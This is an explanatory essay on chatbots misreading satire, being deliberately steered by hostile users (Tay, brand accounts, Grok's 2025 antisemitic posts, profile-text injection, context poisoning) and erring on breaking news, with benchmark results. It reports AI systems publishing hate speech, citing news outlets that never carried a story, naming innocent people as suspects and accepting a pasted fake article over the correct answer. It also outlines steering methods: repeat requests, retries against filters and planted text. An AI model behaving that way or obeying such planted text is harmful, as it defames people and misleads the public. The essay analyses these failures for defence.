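One post on 24 September showed a headline about swastikas on a Jewish student's dormitory door. In the caption, the user claimed that the student had been caught staging the attack and asked Grok for a yes or no. Lead Stories' *New York Post Did NOT Publish Article About Jewish Student's Dorm Door* (2026) traced the photograph of the door to vandalism at a Jewish centre in Tucson, Arizona, in 2021.

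"Yes" would have confirmed that a Jewish student faked a hate crime, and "no" could have suggested that the attack in the headline was real. Grok gave neither of these permitted answers. It described a real but unrelated incident, then said that the screenshot was fabricated. It would have been better to say this first, because the unrelated incident could confuse someone who read only the first lines. Still, the reply was much better than the one about Kirk a year earlier, though it does not show how Grok handled the account's other posts.

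Those posts followed a similar pattern. One paired a fake headline about a knife attack on a Jewish teacher with a caption accusing him of faking the attack. The photograph came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation. Another showed the Australian politician Moss Cass under a headline about laws on abortion, gay sex and marijuana, and asked Grok to begin with "the religious background".

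The posts have no apparent joke apart from the prospect of getting a chatbot to repeat an antisemitic insinuation. The parody label is good evidence that the headlines are false, but the posts may still be harmful. A system that excluded labelled accounts from its sources would avoid repeating the claims, but it would still have to answer users who asked about them.

### Which mistake costs more

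Suppose a system estimates that a message has a probability *p* of being sincere. Let *J* be the cost of taking a joke as sincere, and *F* the cost of taking a sincere message as a joke. Treating the message as a joke has an expected cost of *pF*, and treating it as sincere has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*J*. The system should treat the message as sincere when the first cost is larger, which happens when

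*p* > *J* ÷ (*J* + *F*).

Suppose a passenger stuck at an airport for ten hours writes to the airline's chatbot, "I'll just die here then." This is probably sarcasm. If it is, asking whether the passenger needs medical help wastes a few seconds and may annoy them. If the passenger is ill, a jokey reply could contribute to a death. If the jokey reply would be 999 times as bad a mistake as the unnecessary question, the chatbot should ask whenever it thinks the chance that the passenger means it is above 1 in 1,000. *Sarc7* makes the related point that software that misreads sarcasm may miss a warning hidden in it.

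For a system that writes headlines about named people, the balance is reversed. By publishing the joke about Thompson, X accused him of a crime. Missing a true story for an hour would have done X little harm, because news organizations would have reported it. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a late story, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. Search results that give practical advice also need a high threshold. A reader who gets no summary about eating rocks still gets a page of links, but one who believes the joke could be hurt.

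Questions about a reported death are harder because a mistake either way is serious. Announcing a death based on a joke could terrify a family. Calling a real killing a joke is cruel to the victim's family and helps people who want to deny the event, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". The Star reported that conspiracy theorists were already claiming that AI had generated the footage of Kirk's shooting.

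In that situation, a system can abstain, either by declining to give a verdict or by saying that the matter is not yet known. Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 10 and abstaining carries a penalty of 2. Abstaining then has the lowest expected penalty whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, so a system that is 60% sure a video is real should say that it can't yet tell. But this rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Grok's first replies about Kirk expressed no doubt, and if the model's internal estimate was also close to 0 or 1, the rule would not have stopped them.

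### How well language models recognise irony

The best recent models explain satire extremely well when the prompt identifies it as satire. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from an Australian equivalent, *The Betoota Advocate*. They asked language models to identify the real event, person or phenomenon behind each article and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

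On a sample of 100 Australian articles, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the target and at least 4.9 for the explanation. Four small models that anyone can download scored only about 1.7 to 2.3 for the target. They often restated the article's invented characters and events as fact, the same error Grok made with Thompson. A business may still choose a small model for a public chatbot because it is cheap to run.

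Prompts that divided the task into steps helped the small models explain the jokes. One version asked for the type of narrator, the surface story, the author's real view and the gap between the last two. A version with the same four steps but no literary terms usually worked better, so most of the gain probably came from the steps and not from Booth's theory. The prompt helped little with the harder part, finding the real event.

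The test does not show that GPT-5.6 would have recognised the articles as satire if it had come across them in a stream of posts. Detecting satire is a separate task, on which models score lower. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) asked models to label single sentences as satirical or factual. The sentences came from Romanian news outlets, and the researchers had mixed in words from English, German, French or Italian. GPT-5 mini scored 69.5% on macro-F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses and gives both categories equal weight. Further training raised the score of an open model, Gemma 4 31B, from 68.1% to between 72.6% and 77.5%, depending on the test set.

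This test is deliberately hard. Each sentence appears without the rest of its article, and tags replace the names of people, places and organizations. The tags stop a model from learning that any sentence about a certain politician is satire, but they also remove information that a human reader would use. A chatbot with the whole article and the name of the website should do better.

Sarcasm tests give a similar range. In *CFMS* (2026), two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right 72% to 79% of the time on Chinese and English examples. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), four general-purpose models that can process sound and video scored between 50% and 63% macro-F1 on MUStARD++, an established sarcasm test. A model trained for the task reached 72%, only slightly ahead of a much simpler statistical classifier at 70%. Training on the right examples therefore matters more on this test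 than a model's size or novelty, although the general-purpose models tested were not among the strongest available.

An overall score can hide which mistake a model makes. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used tweets from a 2018 competition and reported results for ironic and sincere tweets separately. With a basic prompt, a Gemini model labelled almost everything ironic, so it was right on 99% of the ironic tweets but only 6% of the sincere ones. A GPT model did better, correctly labelling 80% of the ironic tweets and 67% of the sincere ones. When prompted to reason step by step, it correctly labelled only 47% of the sincere tweets.

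Those errors would matter more on a real platform than in a test with similar numbers of ironic and sincere posts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts about a disaster are ironic. At its test rates with the basic prompt, the GPT model would flag 40 of them, along with 33% of the 950 sincere posts, or about 314. Only 40 of its 354 flags would be right, roughly one in nine. A chatbot that relied on those flags to decide when to joke back would usually be joking with someone who was serious.

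Models do not always use extra context well, even though it should help according to theories of irony. In *MuSaG* (2025), a test of German sarcasm, researchers gave models an extra 15 seconds of the surrounding recording, and the models' performance fell to chance. The researchers suspect that the models attributed the tone of a neighbouring remark to the one they were supposed to judge. A sincere question under a sarcastic social media post poses the same difficulty.

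These scores are hard to compare with human ability. In the Australian and American study, three people marked 50 of one small model's answers, but only to check the AI judge, and all three were among the paper's authors. Nobody measured how well ordinary readers could explain the same articles. In the Romanian study, human annotators supplied the correct labels, so 69.5% measures agreement with them. It doesn't show how often another Romanian reader would agree with those annotators.

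*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same 240 sentences to people and to models, but without any context. One of its sarcastic examples, "I love your new hair, I never thought I'd see beautiful hair like that", could easily be a sincere compliment, and a human judge who doesn't know the speaker and can't see the hair has to guess too.

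These tests also don't measure how models handle jokes about events less than a day old, because they use fixed collections of sentences, clips or articles. Some of the 1,000 satirical articles may have been recent, but they came from two websites, which would need far more than a day to publish that many. The GPT-5.6 models could search the web in that study but mostly didn't, which suggests that they already had the background they needed. For a joke about something that happened this morning, they would have to search, and the results might be mostly other people's jokes.

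To test models on fresh jokes, researchers would have to collect posts within hours of an event, put them to the models immediately, and mark the answers after the facts had settled. They would also need human readers to judge the same posts in those first hours, because anyone who sees the Kirk video a month later already knows that it is real.

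## Users who steer a public bot on purpose

Some users deliberately try to get a company's bot to post a specific vile sentence under the company's name. They may disguise the attempt as a sincere question or, like the parody rabbi's account, as satire. A stranded passenger's sarcasm can also confuse an airline's chatbot, but the passenger isn't trying to make the airline say anything in particular.

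A filter offers less protection against deliberate attacks than against accidents. Suppose it stops 99% of abusive replies, and sincere users accidentally trigger an abusive reply once in 10,000 messages. The bot will then publish an abusive reply to one of their messages in a million. A hostile user who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting past the filter, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one success. After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Real attackers do better because they change their wording after each failure and tell others what worked.

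### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes how Tay imitated a teenage girl's slang. Engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and lines by professional comedians, and expected it to pick up more language from the people it talked to.

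Microsoft already had a successful chatbot, XiaoIce, which it had released in China in 2014. Millions of young people exchanged messages with it every day, according to a New York Times report quoted by Santa Clara University. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) reports that XiaoIce had about 40 million users and describes Tay as a first attempt to see whether such a bot would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment".

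Microsoft may have underestimated how much XiaoIce's environment mattered. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, argued that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who fed it abuse. If so, censorship partly explains XiaoIce's clean record, which gave Microsoft little evidence of how a similar bot would fare on Twitter.

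Microsoft built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, ran studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested the bot specifically to make conversations with it pleasant. People who join a company's study mostly want the product to work, so they would be unlikely to find the weaknesses a hostile crowd found.

Tay began with harmless banter and lame jokes. A few hours after launch, someone posted a link to its account on the message board 4chan and urged others to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to repeat. Soon it was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets within 16 hours, and Microsoft took it offline less than a day after launch. In its final tweet, recorded by Snopes (2016), Tay said it needed sleep after "so many conversations today".

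On 25 March, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised. He wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

Tay returned five days later, on the morning of 30 March. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second and swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private and said it had activated Tay inadvertently during testing, in a statement quoted in The Independent's *TayTweets*. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the message was an automatic reply to people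 who wrote too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself. If so, Tay's own spam protection caused the flood, without any attacker.

### What is known about the cause

Microsoft's account establishes that a group acted together and exploited one specific weakness, but Lee never said what it was. The repeat function is the obvious candidate. The Verge searched through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to say, according to its report, which Zeus News reproduced. This is good evidence because both the requests and the copies could be read.

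Tay also gave offensive replies that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum attributes such replies to language Tay had absorbed from the trolls. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* blamed the data used to train the bot, which could mean data from before the launch. There are many arguments about Hitler and atheism online, so a program that assembled sentences from public text might have produced this one even without learning from the trolls.

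The American research organization MITRE is less cautious. Its record of the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, presents as fact that users skewed Tay's dataset through a feedback loop. PromptRiskDB copies that record. Microsoft's statements give the claim some support. The company promised in its launch material that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and its first statement after the shutdown included the words "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". But Microsoft didn't confirm that the abuse on Wednesday had changed Tay's replies that same day. It could have tested this by putting the same harmless questions to the launch version of Tay and the version from 16 hours later, then counting the abusive answers, but it published no such comparison.

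Accounts of the filtering also conflict. The day after the launch, Fortune (2016) wrote that the company apparently hadn't filtered racist labels or common expletives, while Lee described extensive filtering. Both could be right if the filters covered the replies Tay composed but not the text it repeated, though nobody has confirmed this.

Bots can learn abuse from their users. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made a game called Bot or Not?, in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "hi" and got a racial slur in reply. A handful of players had sent the bot many racist messages so that it would repeat them to others. Garvan removed the slurs and changed the game to tease anyone who tried to put them back.

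### Brand accounts that reprinted users' text

Before Tay, two companies had the same trouble with software that did not learn. In November 2014 the New England Patriots, an American football team, celebrated their millionth Twitter follower by thanking fans with automatically generated pictures of a team shirt, each with a fan's username on the back. One username contained a racist slur, and the team's account published the picture. The Patriots apologised and said their filtering system had failed.

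Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy campaign of early 2015 turned mean tweets into cute pictures made of text. According to a Washington Post article republished by NDTV, a staff member at the news site Gawker noticed that the company's account would arrange a 14-word white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and replied to each with the campaign's hashtag. Coca-Cola's account republished several of the passages before the company ended the campaign.

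The Patriots' case should have been easier to filter because the offensive part was a slur, although software that looks for whole words can miss a slur in a username, which has no spaces. The slogan that Gawker's staff tried on Coca-Cola contains no slur, and many sentences in *Mein Kampf* would also pass a list of banned words. Coca-Cola could not simply reject hostile text either, because its campaign had asked for mean tweets. A safer design would have let each user download the picture and post it from their own account. The company would have lost some control and publicity, but any passage from Hitler would have appeared under the name of the person who chose it.

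These cases weaken Lee's argument that Microsoft couldn't fully predict how people would misuse a bot without learning from mistakes, often in public. He was right in general, but by March 2016 the Patriots and Coca-Cola had already shown what happens when a public bot repeats strangers' words. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, tweeted that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed.

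### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, days after flash floods killed children in Texas, Grok replied to a screenshot on X by naming the person in it as "Cindy Steinberg". It claimed that she was celebrating the deaths and insinuated that her Jewish-sounding surname explained why. A user then asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It also called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News reported that the identification was wrong, that Steinberg was seemingly fictional, and that Grok appeared to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok acknowledged the mistake several times but then repeated the claim, sometimes in the same conversation.

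Users steered Grok here, but less directly than Gawker steered Coca-Cola's account. The question about a historical figure was leading but didn't supply the answer. Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI, the company that develops Grok, traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update had unexpectedly brought back old lines in the instructions that Grok received with each post. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, an engaging reply in the same tone is a hateful one. xAI said it identified the lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at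 a time to see which of them produces the effect.

The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI suspended Grok's replies at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. The company said it had noticed the posts that morning, so it took at least three hours to suspend replies. It also deleted posts and announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that any earlier check on outgoing posts had been weak or absent.

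In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X's safety teams were urgently investigating racist posts Grok had written in response to users' prompts.

### Profile text and prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) compares it to leaving a fake instruction in a document for an AI assistant to read. The user may have asked only for a summary and may never see the planted text.

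It works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and any web pages or posts the system has fetched as one stream of text. Developers train models to follow instructions, but models can't reliably tell which parts of the stream have the authority to give them. An Ars Technica report carried by TagTeam says that developers can therefore only add guardrails that flag suspicious instructions. It compares this to putting a rail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the curve.

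On 11 August 2026, Grok published posts on X that falsely accused Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, of watching child sexual abuse material, and others that called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026) reports that users had put the words in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat them. When someone asked about the posts, Grok's reply attributed them to prompt injection and stated that there was no evidence for the accusation, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which relayed Futurism's reporting.

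Grok's diagnosis is weak evidence, because a chatbot explaining its own error usually lacks the system's internal records and writes a plausible explanation from whatever it can find. The label also fits this case only loosely. If users openly asked Grok to repeat their profiles, the instruction came from people entitled to ask it questions, and the profiles supplied only the words. That is closer to Tay's repeat function than to an instruction hidden in a document.

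This distinction affects the choice of defence, because searching profiles for hidden commands would miss a plain accusation. Checking the finished post would at least show that Grok was about to accuse a named, living person of a serious crime.

### The model, its instructions or the lack of review

xAI blamed the instructions for the posts of July 2025. Its apology called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the text given in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The timing supports this, since the outburst followed the update within hours. So do the ablations, if xAI reported them accurately.

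But on the same day as the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to keep Grok away from two political extremes through its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. There was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", he wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative. The foundation model is the underlying language model, which xAI had said was not to blame. Musk was describing a general difficulty and may not have meant the cause of that day's outburst, but his statement is still hard to reconcile with xAI's.

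Both can be partly right. An ablation shows that this model behaved badly with certain lines and better without them. It doesn't show that any model would praise Hitler if told to match a post's tone and not to worry about giving offence. To separate the two causes, xAI would have had to give the same lines to several models and compare the replies. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Developers train them on unfiltered online text, and he thought the changed instructions had encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. The racist posts of March 2026 also suggest that removing the faulty lines didn't fully fix the problem, though the cause of those posts is unknown.

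The software behind the brand campaigns did what its designers had told it to do and didn't need a language model, so the failures can't be blamed on one. As with Tay and Grok, a stranger's input led to a post on a well-known account, and nobody checked the post first. The lack of review also explains why people try to steer these accounts. A vile post from Coca-Cola is news, while a vile reply in a private chat is only a curiosity that the user could have typed themselves.

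Human review would have been more practical for Tay than the bot's speed suggests. If a reader needed five seconds per tweet, reading 95,000 tweets would take about 132 hours, so Microsoft would have needed nine people reading at any one time over 16 hours. It could have afforded that for a one-day experiment. Review would have slowed the bot somewhat, and it could not have scaled to a bot the size of XiaoIce.

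For a service as large as Grok, only software can check every post. An automatic check would probably have caught the praise of Hitler, and xAI's announcement on 8 July implies the company thought so too. The check would be less likely to catch the 14-word slogan. A strict check would also block a history teacher's question about the 1930s. Since hostile users can retry, some of their attempts will get through.

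Publishing without review is therefore mostly to blame when a bot repeats text on request, because a check before posting would have stopped the harm whatever the model was like. Review would also have kept posts that nobody asked for from the public, but a bot that expresses admiration for Hitler unprompted has a fault in its training or its instructions, and its deployer needs to find out which.

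### Tay and models that do not learn from each conversation

Abuse in one conversation usually doesn't change a current chatbot's underlying model, just as users' corrections about Charlie Kirk's death didn't change Grok's. So these systems don't usually fail the way Tay is popularly thought to have failed, as a friendly bot that learned racism from abusive users. That account may not describe Tay very well either, since users dictated many of its worst tweets.

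Abuse can still outlast a single message. A chatbot rereads the earlier part of a conversation each time it answers, so text planted there keeps influencing it. MITRE's *Thread* warns that this can affect several people when a service lets them share a thread. Replies on X are public threads of this kind, and xAI said the July instructions had reinforced hate speech already present in them. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes how an attacker can also add to the memory of preferences that some agents keep between sessions. Deployers can fix these problems more easily than Garvan could fix his bot, whose stock of phrases he had to clean. They can make the agent leave a poisoned thread or erase the altered memory without repairing the model.

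Users can also steer a bot more slowly, through its training data. PolitiFact describes Grok as trained partly on posts from X, so what users write this year may shape a later version. Developers have weeks or months to clean that material before they use it, compared with the hours Microsoft had.

Tay showed that a bot that repeats text on request will repeat the worst text anyone can think of, whether or not it learns from users. Grok's posts about Musk showed this again ten years later. Before launch, a deployer should pay people to try to make the bot post something that would disgrace the deployer, and should let them keep trying after their first attempts fail.

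Microsoft's own response was more cautious. Tay's successor Zo (2016 to 2019) shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects. If a user persisted, it ended the chat with a line such as "im better than u bye". This did little harm in a bot meant for entertainment. A bot that answers questions about the news can't avoid these subjects, because after an attack on a synagogue, for example, people will ask about religion and politics.

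## Chatbots answering questions about events still unfolding

Most people who ask a chatbot about an attack want to know who did it, who died or whether a video is real, and they often ask before reporters have found out. The event is newer than the model's training data, so a good answer depends on what the chatbot can find within seconds and on whether it says so when it finds nothing reliable.

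### From the question to the answer

A chatbot service first combines the user's question with its standing instructions and often the day's date, then decides whether to search. If it searches, the model turns the question into search terms, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the service copies text from some of them into the model's input. The model then writes an answer using any copied text and patterns learned in training.

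Any of these steps can go wrong. The service may skip the search, leaving the model to rely on old training data. The search may return a page about a similar event, or a fabricated page published before real reports appeared. A false statement in the question can shape the search terms and then the answer. Even when the search returns the right page, the model may write what its training makes more likely instead of what is on the page.

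On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, a reporter asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had done it, according to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Gemini confirmed the news and cited 15 sources. Claude first replied that it had no information about such an event, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes a passage in which ChatGPT attributed the user's confusion to things like "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture.

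Gemini's and Claude's answers show that the news could be found at that hour. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT two days later and got a correct answer from the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) blames the earlier error on the automatic decision about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so services don't search for every question, and companies don't disclose how they decide. Perplexity explained its own error differently, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which apparently led the system to use less computing power on the answer.

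A single retest can't settle the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the service in the meantime. But the Tow Center's explanation is plausible, and it suggests that chatbots may be less likely to search when an event is more surprising. A model whose training data end in 2024 could process a question about an American raid on Caracas as one with a well-known answer, and reply "no" without searching.

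Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, while the Tow Center called them a product defect. The Tow Center has the better argument, since these companies advertise live search and users can't control when it runs. Claude's reply also suggests an easy remedy, which is for the service to search before denying an event that the model has no record of.

### Charlie Kirk, September 2025

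A gunman killed Charlie Kirk on Wednesday 10 September 2025, and the authorities did not name a suspect in custody until Friday morning. Before that, the only accurate answer to "who shot him?" was that the police had not said, but Grok gave a name. It was also dismissing authentic footage as satire.

A rumour spread that the gunman was Michael Mallinson, supposedly a registered Democrat from Utah. When users asked about it, Grok confirmed the story "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported it, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was in the city at the time of the shooting. He told reporters he was shocked by the thousands of social media posts about him, The Star reported.

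CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before the real suspect was identified. Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake, but the wrong man's name and face were already circulating. Nobody has published a count of Grok's correct replies, so the ten posts don't show how often it was wrong. Grok's false citations of three news organizations with different politics made the error worse, because a reader who distrusts chatbots might still believe those organizations.

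On Thursday 11 September, after Charlie Kirk's death had been confirmed, CBS News found a dozen Grok replies that said he was alive. Other Grok replies called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. According to Futurism, another denied that credible reports had confirmed his death or "a posthumous Medal of Freedom from Trump". Perplexity's bot on X wrote that "Charlie Kirk is still alive", and in another post called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario".

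That evening, Google's AI Overviews named Hunter Kozak as the person the FBI was looking for. Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting, so his name probably appeared beside the words "Kirk" and "shooting" in many articles. Google said its systems might have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context". By Friday morning the same search no longer returned the accusation.

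On Friday 12 September, Governor Spencer Cox announced that the suspect was Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from southern Utah. Grok told some users that Robinson was a registered Republican and others that he was a nonpartisan voter. Voter records showed no party affiliation. Grok had also produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one, then warned that AI seemed to have distorted the face and clothes. Perplexity later removed its bot from X, saying the bot lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere.

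The denials of Kirk's death and the accusation against Mallinson need different remedies. By Thursday, reliable reports of the death were widespread, so a better search, or more weight on its results, would have corrected the denials. On Wednesday night, no reliable page named the gunman, so searching harder would mainly have turned up more copies of the rumour.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

At 6:40 p.m. on Sunday 14 December 2025, a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Video showed a bystander wrestling a gun from one of the attackers. News outlets identified him as Ahmed Al Ahmed, a 43-year-old tobacconist who had come to Australia from Syria more than a decade earlier.

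The same day, someone registered a website called The Daily. It published an article that credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional, and included an "exclusive" interview from his hospital bed and praise from the prime minister. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, listed the signs of forgery. The article placed the attack at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, more than a day too early, and the site's other stories all linked to the same page about a carbon emissions target.

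The Australian trade publication Information Age traced how the name Crabtree reached Grok early on Monday. A viral post had presented Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam, and two users took offence. One told Grok to state the "real name of the hero at Bondi Beach", and Grok correctly answered Ahmed. After the other gave it the text of the fake article, Grok changed its answer to Crabtree and repeated the article's account of the prime minister's hospital visit.

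Grok already had the right name but replaced it with the one from the fake page, perhaps because the page gave far more detail than the early news reports did. The name Crabtree then appeared in other conversations, including one with a user who wanted help with a children's book. It presumably reached those threads through search results or nearby posts.

After repeated corrections from users, Grok's replies gradually improved, although it still sometimes credited Crabtree. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok also described the video of the rescue as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and mistook a picture of Ahmed for one of an Israeli hostage. It said footage of the attack came from a cyclone, and withdrew that claim only when a user pressed it to look again. Journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automatic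 reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

Grok deferred to a user both times, but only the one who corrected it about the cyclone was right. The other had pasted a fake article. A chatbot that accepts any confident correction is only as reliable as the people correcting it. It needs to check corrections against other evidence, such as the date of the attack, which the fake article got wrong.

The website's age was another clue. A search system could treat a news site as doubtful if it was registered on the day of the event it describes. That rule would also flag a few legitimate sites, such as an appeal page for the victims, but these would rarely be the only source for the rescuer's name.

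### A two-week test on same-day news

Collections of errors like these can't show how often chatbots get the news right. The largest test of that is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It used each day's top stories from 9 to 22 February 2026 on six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model wrote 25 questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all.

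Each question asked for a specific detail, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks, and offered five answers. The wrong answers were plausible, often a figure close to the correct one or a statement by someone else. Six chatbots answered every question with web search switched on. On four days, the researchers also gave four of the chatbots English questions altered to include a false statement.

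| Chatbot | Correct on same-day news | Correct when the question contained a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are impressive, given that the best systems scored about 60% on a comparable but easier test in 2022. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4 means little, because Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly.

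People who ask about the news don't usually supply five possible answers. On one day in April, the researchers ran the test with and without answer options, and accuracy fell from 87% with them to about 71% without. The drop was 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The 71% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but even that may be too high, because real questions are often vaguer than the ones in the test.

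The chatbots answered 89% to 97% of the English questions correctly with search on, but only 51% to 61% with it off. Guessing would score 20%. Grok 4 made fewer than one error a day with search and about 12 errors in 25 questions without it, so its high score depended heavily on search.

Retrieval also caused most of the errors. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 39% came from failing to find relevant material and another 33% from finding a related source with different details. For example, one Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave it as 10% to 12%. Misreading the correct page caused only 3% of errors, and overriding the evidence with the model's own reasoning or earlier beliefs caused 8%.

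Three language models sorted the errors into these categories, but all three chose the same category for only 55% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. The chatbot's model also chooses the search terms and picks among the results, so it helps cause some of the "retrieval" errors. Still, a company that wants better answers about the news should probably work on its search first.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often cited English-language sources, most often English Wikipedia. Part of the gap comes from the subjects of the Hindi stories, and the researchers' American servers may have biased searches towards English pages. Even so, a bot's high accuracy in English is weak evidence that it will give people in Kanpur accurate answers about an accident there.

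### False premises

For the altered questions, the researchers changed one fact and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question was about a deadly avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC had described the nine people who died, but the question asked who made up "the group of six survivors". The tempting answer, "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", correctly describes the dead. All five substantive options each add up to nine people, so simple addition would have exposed the mistake.

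The scores ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5, which accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. It sometimes chose a wrong option after pointing out the error, though a user who read the whole reply would at least have seen the warning.

The paper is inconsistent about what counted as a correct answer. One passage defines it as abstaining, while another also includes recovering the true facts. The test was small, with 100 questions for each chatbot, and Suzgun and colleagues describe it as suggestive. They designed the false premises to be subtle, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary user's memory error would mislead a chatbot.

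These questions nevertheless resemble many that people ask after an attack, which treat rumours as fact. "Why did Mallinson do it?" assumes that he did. Instructing the chatbot to challenge what a question assumes could reduce this kind of error but make others worse. ChatGPT and Perplexity, for example, wrongly rejected the true premise of the question about Maduro's capture. A chatbot should run a separate search to check the premise before accepting or rejecting it.

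### Pictures from a war

The BBC test of day-old stories mostly involved text, but people also ask chatbots about pictures, and they ask more when a war starts. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to data exported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. On 5 March, Elon Musk encouraged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

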